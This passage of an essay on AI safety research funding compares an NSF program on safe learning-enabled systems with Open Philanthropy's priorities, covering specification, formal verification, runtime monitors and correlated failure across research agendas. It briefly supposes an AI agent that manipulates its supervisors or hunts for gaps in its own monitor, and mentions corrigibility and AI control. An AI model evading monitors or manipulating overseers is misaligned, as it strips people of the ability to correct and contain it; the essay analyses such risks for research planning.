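*Human–AI Safety* (2024) argues that generative AI has rich models of how people behave but lacks a mature way to analyze the feedback loop between a system and its users, which control theory could supply. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that AI safety research largely extends older safety engineering. They think the usual division between near-term and long-term risks is too simple, partly because topics such as robustness to attack matter for both.

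But their review also suggests that academics left to themselves mostly study problems other than the ones Open Philanthropy is concerned about. It sorts the risks that the papers address into eight types, of which noise and outliers were the most common and "undesirable behavior" was the least common. That last type is the closest to Open Philanthropy's concerns and includes corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down. The review probably understates how much research on such behavior exists, because much of it appears in forum discussions and work that hasn't been peer reviewed, and the review leaves out the former and most of the latter.

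The opposing reply is that nobody can write a specification for the failures that matter most. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is difficult, and one of their reasons for worrying about advanced AI is that what people specify tends to differ from what they intend. They would like a rule that an AI system never takes an action likely to harm a person, but this requires formal definitions of harm and causation, which they concede are not easy to give in general. Their world model is also supposed to cover every future effect relevant to safety. A model for a drone has to cover air, motors and walls, but one for an AI system that advises a government might have to cover most of the economy.

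The SLES investigators faced a smaller version of this problem. Alur and colleagues report that formal verification scales badly and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because these usually have no mathematical form. They thought strong bounds on the behavior of language models were hard to achieve in practice. Researchers have since computed sound bounds on the probability that a language model's output meets a given constraint, so this part of the problem now looks less hopeless, although someone still has to supply the constraint.

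I suspect the two sides are partly thinking of different failures. An engineer can specify that an AI agent never connects to a computer outside an approved list, and a secure monitor can enforce that rule however clever the agent is. It is harder to specify and enforce a rule that the agent never manipulates the people who supervise it. SLES methods could plausibly help limit what an advanced system can do, but they are much less likely to help control its goals.

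Even the first kind of help needs work that NSF didn't ask for in SLES. NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so the teams didn't need to consider a learned component that looks for gaps in its own monitor. A Simplex monitor that works for a drone would need a new analysis before anyone relied on it to contain a capable agent.

Limiting what advanced systems can do is also no longer neglected among the donors' grantees. Redwood Research, for example, is best known for work on AI control. As SLES methods become more useful for advanced AI, they move closer to research the philanthropy already supports, and the correlation goes up. For the problem the donors cared about, I would put SLES around the 5 and 10 percent rows. It probably protects much better against ordinary failures of robots and vehicles, which NSF also wanted to prevent.

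### An assumption both sides share

Both sides of this dispute mostly treat safety as a technical property of a system, so the researcher's job is finished when the system behaves well. The SLES teams wanted to prove or measure safety. In 2021, Open Philanthropy asked for better training methods and a better understanding of what models compute.

A system can behave exactly as designed and still do great harm if its owners use it to seize power, or switch off a monitor because it slows the system down. Dalrymple and colleagues say that AI safety is a societal problem as well as a technical one, and that technical solutions won't be enough unless people everywhere adopt them. They want society to decide collectively how much risk is acceptable, although their paper concentrates on the engineering. Alur and colleagues have a category for safety "with respect to people", and note that spilled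 water that is a nuisance in a laboratory is a danger in the home of someone who needs care. Among the SLES awards, Ohio State's project on how people adapt to algorithms comes closest to addressing these concerns.

This matters for the portfolio because a shared assumption makes agendas fail together even if they have nothing else in common. Return to two agendas that each have a 50 percent chance of failing. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that technical solutions won't help because companies or governments don't use them, and that the two agendas are otherwise independent. The chance that both fail is then

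0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375² = 0.3125,

where 0.375 is each agenda's chance of failing for its own reasons. That is a correlation of 0.25, and the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 75 to about 69 percent. Adding a third technical agenda, or a tenth, could never raise it above 80 percent.

Open Philanthropy also funds work on AI policy, so its giving as a whole is less exposed to this than its technical grants are. SLES added no policy work. A proposal to study why companies switch off their monitors would not have offered NSF an end-to-end safety property, and it would not have fit any of the four areas in the 2021 request.
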